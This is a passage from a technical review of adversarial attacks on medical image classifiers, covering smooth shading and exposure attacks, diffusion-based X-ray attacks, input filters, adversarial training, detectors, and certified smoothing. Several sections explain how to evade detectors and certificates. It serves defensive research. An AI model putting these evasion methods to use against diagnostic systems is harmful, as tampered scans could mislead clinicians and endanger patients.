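One setting appears in both experiments. Its white-box rate on ResNet50 was 38.69% in one and 36.89% in the other, and its transfer rate to MobileNet was 7.57% and 11.35%, respectively. Results for the same setting vary between experiments, so differences of three or four points between rows mean little.

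Tian and colleagues also used 240 X-rays that had fooled ResNet50 to look for the regions where the shading caused the error. These regions lay mostly at the top and bottom of the image, and the team suggested that network designers take this spatial variation into account. However, a polynomial tends to reach its largest values near the edges, so the pattern may partly reflect the shape of the shading field.

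### Exposure changes on retinal photographs

A camera can light and photograph the retina only through the pupil. *Modeling and Enhancing Low-quality Retinal Fundus Images* (2020) describes how stray light enters the gap between eye and camera and makes the exposure uneven. In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (2020), Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues used this kind of uneven exposure to attack networks that grade diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced). The images came from EyePACS, a large public collection, and any wrong grade counted as a success.

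The attack is based on exposure bracketing, in which a photographer takes the same scene at darker and brighter exposures. It makes several copies of the photograph, each multiplied by a constant $2^{e}$, and splits every copy into a Laplacian pyramid, a stack of levels ordered from the finest detail to the coarsest structure. At each level it blends the copies with weights that sum to 1 at every position, then rebuilds the photograph. Gradient steps adjust the weights until the network gives the wrong grade.

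Every copy is the same photograph times a constant, and the pyramid is a linear operation, so the blend at level *l* reduces to

$$\hat X^{e,l} = \Big(\sum_{i} W_i^{l}\,2^{e_i}\Big)\odot \hat X^{l}$$

if one ignores pixels that hit pure white. Here $\hat X^{l}$ is level *l* of the original photograph, $W_i^l$ is the weight map for copy *i*, and the bracket is a gain for each position. With one level, the attack can brighten each pixel separately, which produces static. With several, a gain on a coarse level acts over a wide area, and a gain on a fine level only strengthens or weakens detail that is already there. A plain patch of retina therefore stays plain. The fine gains can still differ from one pixel to the next, so the change is not strictly low frequency.

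Cheng and colleagues called this method BEF. In a second version, CBEF, each pixel becomes a weighted sum of its neighbours in all the exposures, usually over a 3 by 3 square. The table gives success rates for attacks computed on ResNet50.

| Method | Pyramid levels | ResNet50 (%) | Transfer to MobileNet (%) | Transfer to EfficientNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEF | 1 | 100 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
| BEF | 3 | 98.6 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
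| BEF | 5 | 94.6 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| CBEF | 1 | 100 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| CBEF | 3 | 99.6 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| CBEF | 5 | 98.9 | 25.2 | 29.7 |

Three-level BEF changed the photographs very little. Its lowest SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.97, while the best noise attack reached 0.95. But three-level BEF transferred worse than plain FGSM, which reached 13.6% on MobileNet and 14.8% on EfficientNet with a limit of 32 grey levels. Suppressing the static removed most of the attack's transfer, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found on X-rays.

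CBEF transferred far better, but its best SSIM was 0.7 and it tended to over-expose the photograph. Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign that grading is sensitive to exposure and to low contrast. However, a 3 by 3 weighted sum can also blur or sharpen an image, so exposure may not explain the whole effect. The high transfer rates also depend on one setting, and fell to 36.5% and 37.3% with 5 by 5 squares and three levels. When the attacks were computed on EfficientNet, CBEF fooled ResNet50 on 24.9% of images, while repeated FGSM fooled it on 54.7%.

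### Diffusion models and realistic X-rays

Newer attacks use a generative model to keep the image realistic. *Prompt2Perturb* (P2P), an attack on breast ultrasound classifiers, argues that a fixed perturbation budget does not match what people perceive. *CoRPA* (2025) alters the clinical concepts in a radiology report and generates a chest X-ray to match. The new X-ray might show a different disease, in which case the classifier's changed answer would be correct.

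*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) alters a patient's existing X-ray with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The attack compresses the X-ray into a smaller array of numbers, adds noise, removes it using the prompt "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", and converts the result back into an image. The word *t* is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. The attack trains the text encoder until the prompt steers the rebuilt X-ray towards a wrong diagnosis, leaving the image generator and the classifier unchanged. It sets no limit on how much each pixel can change, but it keeps the successful image closest to the original.

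For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUCs of three classifiers fell from 0.79, 0.76 and 0.68 to 0.39, 0.56 and 0.40. For 15 labels at once, AUCs fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. The altered films had an average SSIM of 0.91 with the originals, compared with 0.81 for PGD. One clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease images, so the attack may have altered the visible disease in up to about a quarter of the multi-disease images.

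Pal and colleagues concluded that their diffusion attack did more damage than FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner. But their PGD attack was oddly weak. It lowered ResNet's AUC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues had cut a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0% with changes of about five grey levels. The comparison therefore probably overstates the advantage of the diffusion attack.

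Pal and colleagues did not measure the spatial frequencies of the changes, so it is unclear how smooth they are. Gaussian smoothing raised the AUC under their attack only from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it only to 0.465. We can't tell from the smoothing result whether the changes are smooth, although the small gains would fit a smooth change, because the same filter also did little against PGD's ordinary noise, raising the AUC only from 0.496 to 0.512.

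*IDATA* (2026), a study of photographs, gives a reason for doubt. It reports that diffusion attacks that alter the whole compressed image add unnecessary high-frequency noise, and it confines the change to the low-frequency part to prevent this. The criticism may apply only in part to Pal and colleagues, who alter the prompt and not the compressed image. The decoder can add new edges and texture even when the change to the compressed image is smooth.

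There is also no control for the reconstruction. Compressing an X-ray and reconstructing it with an ordinary prompt would lose some fine detail, which might lower the AUC without any attack. Lost detail can pull an AUC towards 0.5 but wouldn't normally push it far below, since that requires ranking healthy patients above sick ones more often than not. The AUCs of 0.39 and 0.40 for atelectasis are therefore good evidence that the optimisation had an effect, while the multi-disease AUCs, just under 0.5, are weaker evidence.

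### Attack or bad image?

One objection is that a film with one side almost white is simply a bad image, which a radiologist would ask to replace, so calling the shading an attack adds nothing when a classifier fails on it. The objection has force because large shading changes harm classifiers without any optimisation. *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) applies fixed masks of uneven light to ordinary photographs and reports a high success rate, though it makes the masks without training data or a network.

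Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, found a similar effect on chest X-rays. They tested four pretrained encoders, networks that turn an X-ray into a list of features, each with a small classifier on top. Multiplying every pixel by 2.2 cut the AUC of one from 0.63 to 0.53 and of another from 0.58 to 0.50. SPSA, an optimised black-box attack, with a limit of 51 grey levels, did not change the AUC of three of the four.

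However, brightening by a factor of 2.2 raises a pixel from 100 to 220, more than twice the change SPSA could make. SPSA also aimed to disturb the encoder's features rather than the diagnosis, and the classifiers were weak to begin with. The result shows that plain brightening can do more harm than a much smaller optimised change, but not what an optimised shading field of the same size as the brightening would do.

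The objection can be answered by comparing optimised and random shading fields of equal size. If the random fields flip almost as many diagnoses, the classifier has a problem with image quality that puts patients at risk even without an attacker. If the optimised fields flip many more, the difference is due to the attack.

Neither Tian and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues ran such a control, so Tian's 38.69% could be due mostly to optimisation or mostly to strong shading. The transfer rates of 7.57% and 20.07% are even harder to interpret, because any field of that size might have the same effect on those networks.

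A random control matters more for smooth fields than for noise. In the linear model, the best perturbation built from *K* independent patterns moves the score √*K* times as far as a typical random one of the same L2 size. This ratio is 224 for all the pixels of a 224 by 224 grey image, 28 for the 784 slow waves at *r* = 1/8, and about 4 for a field with 16 adjustable points. With only 16 points, the best of 100 random fields would probably move the score more than half as far as the best possible field.

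In *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020) simulated a bias field, the smooth shading that magnetic resonance scanners produce because their magnetic field is uneven. They interpolated the field from 4 by 4 control points and capped it so that no pixel changed by more than 30% of its value. A pixel at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 could therefore move by 61 of 255 grey levels. They then used a single gradient step to choose the control point values that most disturbed a network outlining the heart muscle.

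They plotted optimised fields against random ones as attacks, and compared the two as training data. After training on healthy hearts only, the network had an average Dice score of 84.1 on healthy and diseased hearts. Further training raised the average to 85.2 with random fields and to 86.8 with optimised fields. Both kinds of field came from the same model, so the 1.6-point difference is a fair estimate of the benefit of optimisation in training.

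A follow-up from the same group, *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), found a smaller benefit with very few labelled scans. Optimising the bias field raised the Dice score from 78.6 to 79.6 on hearts and from 60.9 to 61.2 on prostates, while optimising added noise raised it by 1.6 and 3.3 points. The smaller gain for shading agrees with the √*K* argument, but a benefit in training only indirectly measures how much harm a field does. A single gradient step may also produce a field much less harmful than the worst one, so these comparisons could understate what a determined attacker would gain.

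## Experiments on defences and detectors for medical images

One defence trains a network on the smooth shading changes that most mislead it. Others clean an image before classification, reject images that look altered, or prove that a small enough change cannot alter the network's output. Researchers have tested nearly all of these defences on noise-like perturbations, so their effectiveness against smooth ones has to be inferred largely from how each one works.

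### Filtering the image first

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* tests three input filters on a network that outlines thyroid nodules. The attacker had 500 queries per nodule and could see the correct outline, which a real attacker usually wouldn't have. One attack strengthened the speckle (the grainy texture of ultrasound) near the edge of the network's outline. It cut the average Dice score on 31 test nodules from 76 to 47. The other disturbed a band of mostly middle frequencies and cut the score to 65. With the same number of queries, the pixel version of SimBA cut it only to 75.

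The simplest filter was a slight blur followed by a 3 by 3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The second averaged the network's outputs over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies. The third added other random changes, including small brightness shifts, and gave more weight to pixels on which the copies agreed.

| Defence | Speckle attack: Dice gain | Speckle attack: loss recovered | Frequency attack: Dice gain | Frequency attack: loss recovered |
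|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur and median filter | 10 points | 36% | 1.5 points | 21% |
| Five rescaled, blurred copies | 9 points | 29% | 1.6 points | 17% |
| Five copies weighted by agreement | 8 points | 28% | 0.9 points | 8% |

The recovered shares are averages over individual images, so they differ from the ratios of the average scores. The gains against the speckle attack were statistically significant, but those against the frequency attack were not. With 31 nodules, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting gains as small as those it observed against the frequency attack. That result was reported as inconclusive and does not prove that filters fail against frequency attacks.

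The blur's effect on each frequency is easy to calculate. Its width σ is 1 pixel and the images are 256 pixels wide, so it multiplies a wave with *f* cycles across the image by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 f^2/256^2}$$

In the band that the attack could disturb, the blur keeps 99% of a wave at 5 cycles, 65% at 38 and 4% at 102. It could therefore remove waves at the top of the band, but it would barely weaken those at the bottom and would weaken smooth shading even less.

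Even the speckle would shrink by only about 17% under the filter's 1-pixel blur, because the attack had already smoothed it with a 1.5-pixel blur. That may be one reason why no defence recovered more than 36% of the lost score.

Some defences deliberately keep low frequencies. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Haar wavelet transform, which turns every 2 by 2 square of pixels into an average and horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. The network keeps the averages, learns how much of the horizontal and vertical differences to keep, discards the diagonal ones and rebuilds the image. Smooth shading lies almost entirely in the averages, so it passes through. The network also adds features of the unfiltered image, so some diagonal noise can still reach the later layers.

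The tests used PGD under both kinds of budget and an attack concentrated in high frequencies. On lung nodules in CT scans, a standard network had a Dice score of 37.6 under L-infinity PGD, and the new network had 69.5. Under the high-frequency attack, the scores were 35.3 and 71.8. None of these attacks was restricted to low frequencies.

The filter also seems to have contributed little to the improvement. On thyroid ultrasound, the starting network scored 40.6 under L-infinity PGD. A block that gathers information from a wider area raised this to 50.2, adding random noise to the network's features during training raised it to 62.8, and the wavelet step raised it to 65.4. The wavelet step was added last and contributed about a tenth of the total gain.

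A stronger filter would reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in their *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that the diagnostic part of a medical image often occupies only a few pixels, so cleaning the image risks removing it.

### Adversarial training

In one experiment on cancer images, researchers trained VGG16 networks to recognise malignancy in lung nodules on CT, lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. Accuracy on unaltered images was 75.4%, 76.4% and 93.6%, respectively. PGD with a limit of 0.004 on each input value cut it to 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%. The researchers then retrained the networks adversarially, with PGD images making up half of every batch, and accuracy on attacked images rose by up to 42.9, 35.7 and 73.2 percentage points.

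The benefit of adversarial training shrank as the test attack got larger, and the networks failed to learn when the training perturbations were too large. The networks trained on PGD were tested only on PGD, FGSM and BIM, a repeated form of FGSM. These attacks are closely related, since all three step along the sign of the gradient with no limit on frequency. Hirano and colleagues, working on skin, retinal and chest images, had found that adversarial training generally did not make their classifiers more robust.

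Dong and colleagues' benchmark of adversarially trained diagnostic models also focuses mainly on L-infinity attacks. A budget of ε = 8/255 allows a smooth drift of up to 8 grey levels, so a network that resisted every perturbation within that budget would resist the drift too. However, PGD only looks for the worst perturbation it can find, which is seldom smooth, and shading that follows an imaging fault can be several times larger than the budget.

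Vision-language models show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to answer questions about medical images, using about 89,000 image-question pairs from eight types of imaging. They trained some versions on ordinary images and others on images perturbed with PGD, then tested all of them with and without PGD. The "reasoning" versions write out their steps before answering.

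| Version of the model | Accuracy, unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary training, direct answers | 95.4 | 26.1 |
| Ordinary training, reasoning | 94.3 | 25.1 |
| Adversarial training, direct answers | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| Adversarial training, reasoning | 91.5 | 84.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 17 points but made the model far more fragile than the original, which had kept 59.5% under attack. Pramana and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning helps the model compensate for misleading visual cues. However, the two adversarially trained versions differ by only 2.2 points, and the direct version did better on unaltered images. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only PGD on the image, not the Carlini-Wagner attack or attacks aimed at the reasoning.

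None of these experiments can show whether training reduced a network's sensitivity to smooth changes, |*Pw*|, along with its overall sensitivity, |*w*|. Sharma and colleagues' attacks on defended ImageNet networks give reason to doubt that it did. Rerunning PGD on the trained medical networks with each step confined to the slow waves would test this with little compute.

Hanif and colleagues came closer to training against low frequencies. Their training method for segmentation networks uses a compression-like attack, VAFA, which does most of its damage through the low frequencies. But VAFA changes images by rounding, which differs from shading, and robustness to one may not carry over to the other.

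### Detecting altered images

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to flag altered images. The case for detection in medicine begins with Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They attacked classifiers for diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax and melanoma. PGD with ε = 1/255 reduced accuracy to 0% on the first two and 0.4% on the third.

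They concluded that medical classifiers are easier to attack than photograph classifiers, which they said often require perturbations of more than 8/255. The results are not directly comparable, because the photograph figure is for attacks that had to produce a chosen label, while theirs could produce any wrong one. Guo and colleagues had fooled an ImageNet network on every photograph with root-mean-square changes of 1.3 grey levels. The cancer-imaging experiment used the same attacks on both kinds of image, and the gap was smaller. Most attacks succeeded below 0.004 on the medical images and needed more than 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

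Ma and colleagues offered two reasons for the fragility. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, so the regions where a small change affects the output are large. They called this a partial answer, since some photographs have complex textures too. They put more weight on the second, that networks designed to sort photographs into a thousand classes are too large for simple diagnostic tasks. The loss rose much more steeply around medical images than around photographs, which fits this explanation. But the comparison used the same architecture for each task, and showing that size is the cause would require training networks of different sizes on the same medical task.

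The same attacked images were easy to detect. A classifier turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer turns those into a diagnosis. One detector measured how densely the features of training images from the predicted class clustered around those of the new image. It separated attacked from clean images with an AUC above 0.99 for every attack and dataset. A random forest trained on the raw features had an AUC above 0.98. Detectors trained on one attack also recognised the others perfectly. On photographs, such detectors often have an AUC below 0.8 against some of these attacks.

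Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, worked out why. Take a classifier with two classes, where $z_i$ is a feature in the second-last layer and $v_{i0}$ and $v_{i1}$ are the weights that connect it to the two outputs. If an attacker wants class 1, the slope of the loss *J* with respect to that feature is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)\,(v_{i0}-v_{i1})$$

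where $p_1$ is the current score for class 1. The first factor is always positive and training has fixed the second, so every step of the attack pulls each feature in the same direction. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient on the image, so its steps do not get smaller as $p_1$ approaches 1. The attack keeps pushing long after the diagnosis has flipped, and the features end up where no genuine image has any.

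This derivation does not depend on spatial frequency, so the same pull applies to smooth attacks, and a feature-based detector does not inherently miss them as a noise filter does. However, a smooth attack has fewer directions available and may only just cross the decision boundary, which would leave the features closer to normal. Ma and colleagues used only FGSM, BIM, PGD and the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner, so their results can't show which effect is larger. Such a detector might also flag naturally shaded films, which would be useful if the classifier fails on those as well.

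In *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2024) tested their detector against low-frequency attacks, among others. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, trained to reproduce the Fourier transforms of clean brain scans. If it rebuilds a scan's transform badly, the scan is treated as suspicious and never reaches the classifier, which grades dementia. Clean scans made up 37% of the test set, and the rest came in equal parts from seven attacks, three of which changed only the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform.

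Under attack, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 51.6% at ε = 4/255 and 47.1% at ε = 8/255. With the detector in front of it, accuracy was about 91%, apparently measured only on the scans that the detector let through. The paper pools the seven attacks, but the low-frequency ones made up 27% of the test set. If the detector had missed all of these and each had fooled the classifier, accuracy on the scans let through could not have exceeded about 73%, even if every other scan had been classified correctly. The detector must therefore have stopped most of them, or many of them failed to fool the classifier.

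The term "low frequency" is used loosely here, since a single wavelet split keeps a quarter of the coefficients, comparable to *r* = 1/2, and allows waves as short as about four pixels. Real shading would be harder to catch with this detector, because it would change only a few Fourier coefficients in the part of the spectrum where brain scans have most of their energy and probably differ most between patients.

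Two other details make the 91% hard to interpret. The autoencoder was trained on the entire dataset, apparently including the test scans, which would make clean test scans look more normal than new ones. Accuracy on the scans the detector accepted also doesn't measure how many clean scans it rejected.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Yao and colleagues used their explanation to design an attack that evades the detectors. They recorded the features of clean images of the target class at every layer and fitted a Gaussian mixture to each layer's features, which models them as several overlapping clusters. The attack minimises its usual loss plus a penalty for the distance between the altered image's features and the nearest cluster. This changes the diagnosis while keeping the features close to those of clean images.

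PGD with the penalty still changed 90.9% of the diagnoses on pneumonia X-rays when the perturbation was limited to 1/256, a single grey level.

| Detector | AUC against ordinary PGD | AUC against PGD with hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Density of nearby training images | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (spacing of nearest neighbours) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.34 |
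| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The attacker needed the classifier's weights and suitable training images, but did not need to know which detector was in use. An AUC of 0.00 means that every altered image scored as more typical than every genuine one, so a defender who also flagged unusually average images would catch them all. The attacker could respond by aiming for an ordinary distance from the centre. The learned detectors had trained only on undisguised attacks, and retraining them on disguised ones might restore part of their performance.

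Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, tested five published defences with adaptive attacks, keeping the L-infinity limits that the defences' inventors had used. For a detector based on a single Gaussian, they added the detector to the attack's loss, replacing its unstable formula with the squared distance from the mean. Against an ensemble of networks, they computed an FGSM pattern for each member and averaged the patterns. Against a network with a built-in denoiser, they trained their own copies of the design and transferred the perturbations, without using the target's weights.

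| Defence | Images | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, original attack (%) | Accuracy, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Gaussian detector | Chest X-ray, 14 findings | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4 |
| One Gaussian per class, plus adversarial training | Pneumonia X-ray | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| One Gaussian per class, plus adversarial training | Retinal OCT | 99 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| Ensemble, plus adversarial training | Lung nodules on CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0 |
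| Built-in denoiser | Pneumonia X-ray | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Radial basis function layers | Chest X-ray, any finding | 84.6 | 50 | 22.9 |

Levy and colleagues concluded that state-of-the-art medical defences provide no security. This is fair for the detector, the ensemble and the denoiser. The other two defences kept some accuracy, though it was below chance on the two-class tasks. Levy and colleagues rebuilt the ensemble and the radial basis function defence with different networks because the originals had performed poorly on the available data, so the results for these two are weaker evidence about the original systems.

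They did not restrict any attack to low frequencies. But choosing a smooth perturbation is a crude adaptive attack against a filter, and it requires no knowledge of the filter's settings. Guo and colleagues got past JPEG compression this way. An attacker facing both a low-pass filter and a feature detector could keep each step inside the low-frequency block and add Yao and colleagues' penalty to the loss. Both constraints would have to be met within the same small set of directions, so the attack might need a larger and more visible change.

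Levy and colleagues would rather stop the attacker from reaching the image. They recommend securing hospital image networks and using digital signatures, which the DICOM standard for medical image files already supports. The scanner computes a short code from the file and encrypts it with a private key. Any workstation can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed.

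A digital signature protects against smooth and fine perturbations equally well, which no other defence in this section does. It doesn't protect against problems that arise before signing, so an unevenly exposed image can still be correctly signed. Finlayson and colleagues worried about clinics that profit from a diagnosis, and such a clinic may control both the scanner and its signing key.

### Certificates and the Shadow Attack

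Certified defences aim to end the contest with a proof. The version that Pramana and colleagues describe, randomised smoothing, runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

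can alter it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers every perturbation inside that radius, smooth ones included, and holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. In practice the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the certificate comes with a small chance of error. Pramana and colleagues say that certification is still expensive for large vision-language models.

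The certified radius is small compared with ordinary changes in shading. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a top answer that gets 99% of the votes against 1% for the next, *R* is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour input, that is about 0.4 grey levels each. Brightening the whole image by one grey level is a change of 1.5 in L2 norm, and brightening a mid-grey image by 5% is a change of 9.7, about 17 times the radius. Certifying a uniform change of 8 grey levels would take σ = 5.2, about five times the full range from black to white.

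Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) exploited this gap with the Shadow Attack. It penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall changes in colour, and changes that differ between the colour channels, but does not keep the perturbation within an L2 or L-infinity budget. This produces a large, smooth, nearly colourless change that looks like a shadow across the photograph. The attack also optimises over noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label wins the smoothed classifier's vote by a wide margin.

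The system then certifies the altered image, with a radius comparable to those of genuine photographs. The certificate is mathematically valid because every image within that radius does receive the same label, but the label is wrong. A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable around the image the system receives, and the original photograph lies far outside the radius. Anyone who treated a large certified radius as a sign that an image was genuine would be misled by the attacker's images.

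A smooth change suits this attack well because a broad shadow remains after averaging over noisy copies of the image. That averaging tends to weaken perturbations that depend on precise pixel values. Ghiasi and colleagues worked with photographs, where a wrong certified label is easier to spot than on an X-ray.

### Defences aimed at shading

Intensity normalisation, the simplest defence against brightness changes, subtracts an image's average brightness and divides by its standard deviation. If an attacker replaces every pixel *x* with *ax* + *c*, for any positive *a*, the normalised image does not change. Normalisation therefore cancels a uniform change in exposure, unless the change pushes pixels past white. The brightening test by Mansur and colleagues multiplied every pixel by 2.2, so normalisation could not recover any detail above grey level 116.

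Normalisation barely weakens a perturbation that changes gradually from one side of the image to the other. For example, if a half-wave adds 8 grey levels on the left and subtracts 8 on the right of an image whose standard deviation is 50, and the wave is unrelated to the image content, the standard deviation rises to about 50.3 and normalisation shrinks the wave by only 0.6%. Many medical networks already normalise their inputs. Lu and Wang's group did so as routine preparation for liver MRI and thyroid ultrasound, and L-infinity PGD still reduced the Dice scores of most of the networks they tested to below 50.

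Bias-field correction estimates the shading in an image and removes it. Typical methods for MRI assume that each tissue has roughly one brightness, fit a smooth field to the logarithm of the scan and divide it out. This assumption is reasonable for brain scans but not for chest X-rays, where a broad bright area may be pneumonia. A correction fine enough to remove an attacker's patch could remove the opacity too. An attacker who knows the correction method can also choose a field that varies slightly too fast for it to follow. Direct tests of correction against optimised shading seem to be scarce, so the case for it is mainly theoretical.

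Training on optimised shading has the best experimental support of the three, but Chen, Qin and colleagues measured its benefit on ordinary scans. To test whether the trained network also resists a shading attack, someone would have to attack it with new fields, ideally using more than one gradient step.

Randomised smoothing can also be adapted to shading. Suppose that log *b* is linearly interpolated from a 4 by 4 grid of control points, as in some simulated bias fields. Multiplying an image by two such fields adds their control-point values. A defender can therefore add Gaussian noise to the 16 values instead of the pixels, and the same theorem gives a radius in terms of those values. With σ = 0.1, or random shading of about 10%, and votes of 99% to 1%, the radius is 0.23, which covers any uniform brightening of up to 6% and a change of up to 26% at a single control point.

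This guarantee is much more useful for shading than the 0.4 grey levels above, but it applies only to fields that the grid can produce, and only while no pixel reaches pure black or white. It does not cover an attacker who uses a finer grid, just as the L2 guarantee did not cover the Shadow Attack, whose perturbations fell outside the L2 radius. How useful the certificate is therefore depends on the number of control points, and choosing that number requires knowing how quickly brightness varies in images from real scanners.

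## Evidence from human readers and from clinical practice

Most diagnostic classifiers are used alongside a clinician who sees the same image and might notice a smooth change to it. The chance of noticing depends on human eyesight, the monitor and the anatomy in the image.

### How well the eye sees slow changes

The contrast sensitivity function describes the smallest contrast at which people can detect a simple pattern, such as a grating of light and dark bars, on a plain background (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024, *castleCSF*). Sensitivity is the inverse of that contrast. Spatial frequency is measured in cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field, so a grating has a higher frequency when seen from further away. According to *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function*, sensitivity usually peaks at 2 to 6 cycles per degree and falls at lower and higher frequencies.

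Medical monitors follow a standard based on one point of this curve. The DICOM Standards Committee's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026) sets how much light a monitor should emit for each pixel value, so that equal steps in pixel value look about equally large in dark and bright areas. Its unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest brightness step an average observer can see in a grating of 4 cycles per degree. The committee acknowledges that no display function can make steps look equal at all spatial frequencies. In the vision model behind the standard, the eye is less sensitive to gradual changes in brightness because it seems to subtract a blurred copy of the scene, much as Brunet-Imbault and colleagues did with heel X-rays.

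The table applies that model to a chest film 35 cm wide, shown at life size on a screen of average medical brightness (100 candelas per square metre) and viewed from 60 cm. The last column shows how much contrast a viewer needs to see each pattern relative to the first row, assuming each pattern covers the whole film.

| Pattern on the 224-pixel image | Wavelength on the film | Cycles per degree | Contrast needed |
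|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating light and dark pixels | 3.1 mm | 3.4 | 1 |
| Fastest wave at *r* = 1/8 | 26 mm | 0.40 | 2.6 times |
| Fastest wave at *r* = 1/16 | 54 mm | 0.19 | about 5 times |
| Fastest wave at *r* = 1/32 | 117 mm | 0.09 | outside the model's range |
| Half-wave across the film | 700 mm | 0.015 | outside the model's range |

When a monitor enlarges the image to life size, static computed for a 224-pixel classifier is therefore close to the eye's peak sensitivity, and smooth patterns are far below the peak. The model fits measurements from about 0.2 cycles per degree upwards, and the greyscale data that Ashraf and colleagues pooled begin at 0.125. Neither range covers a gradual change in brightness across a whole film, which has a lower spatial frequency.

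Lower sensitivity alone does not make typical attacks invisible. In the same model, the 54 mm wave becomes visible on a plain grey screen when it varies by about 1.2 grey levels from trough to crest. Koga and Takemoto's chest X-ray patterns could vary by about 20 grey levels. Sund (2022), in *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges*, found that ten observers needed about half a just-noticeable difference to see bars on a medical monitor, where one 8-bit grey level equalled 2.1 just-noticeable differences. Sund called these bars low-frequency, but at 4 cycles per degree they are near the peak of the contrast sensitivity curve, so the result does not apply to shading.

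Anatomy probably does more than the limits of human vision to hide smooth changes. The lungs, heart and spine differ from one another by far more than 20 grey levels, and a radiologist has no unaltered copy for comparison. A smooth patch also has no sharp outline, and *Contrast sensitivity of digital imaging display systems* (2009) reports that viewers found discs with fuzzy edges harder to detect than sharp-edged ones on both a consumer monitor and a medical one.

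### Window settings

Radiologists can change how much contrast the monitor gives to shading by setting a window, which spreads a chosen range of pixel values over the full grey scale. Values below the range appear black and those above it white. On CT, the values are in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1,000. The usual abdominal window is 200 HU wide and centred on 40, according to *Human visual perception-based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings*. In *New liver window width in detecting hepatocellular carcinoma*, two radiologists preferred windows that averaged about 120 HU wide.

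If a scan brightens by 10 HU from one side to the other, the drift is 13 grey levels in the 200 HU window and 21 in the 120 HU window. In a 1,500 HU window, which is common for lungs, it is under 2 grey levels and hard to notice. A reader can cancel a uniform change in brightness by moving the centre of the window, but this does not remove a gradient.

A window can also hide a change completely. Lung tissue is solid black in an abdominal window, so shading added there does not appear on the monitor. The change is still present in the input of a classifier that receives the full range of values or a differently windowed copy.

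### Clinicians judging altered electrocardiograms

The reader studies most relevant to smooth perturbations used electrocardiograms (ECGs), line traces of the heart's electrical activity. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that sorts recordings from a single lead into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. Ordinary PGD left square steps in the trace that no heart would produce. They therefore let PGD adjust a raw pattern θ but added only a blurred version of it to the trace:

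$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta \circledast K_i$$

Each $K_i$ is a Gaussian blur, and ⊛ slides it along θ, averaging neighbouring values. The widest blur covers 19 samples, or 63 milliseconds of recording. Because the gradient passes through the blur, each step accounts for what the blur will remove. The attack changed the network's classification of 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly.

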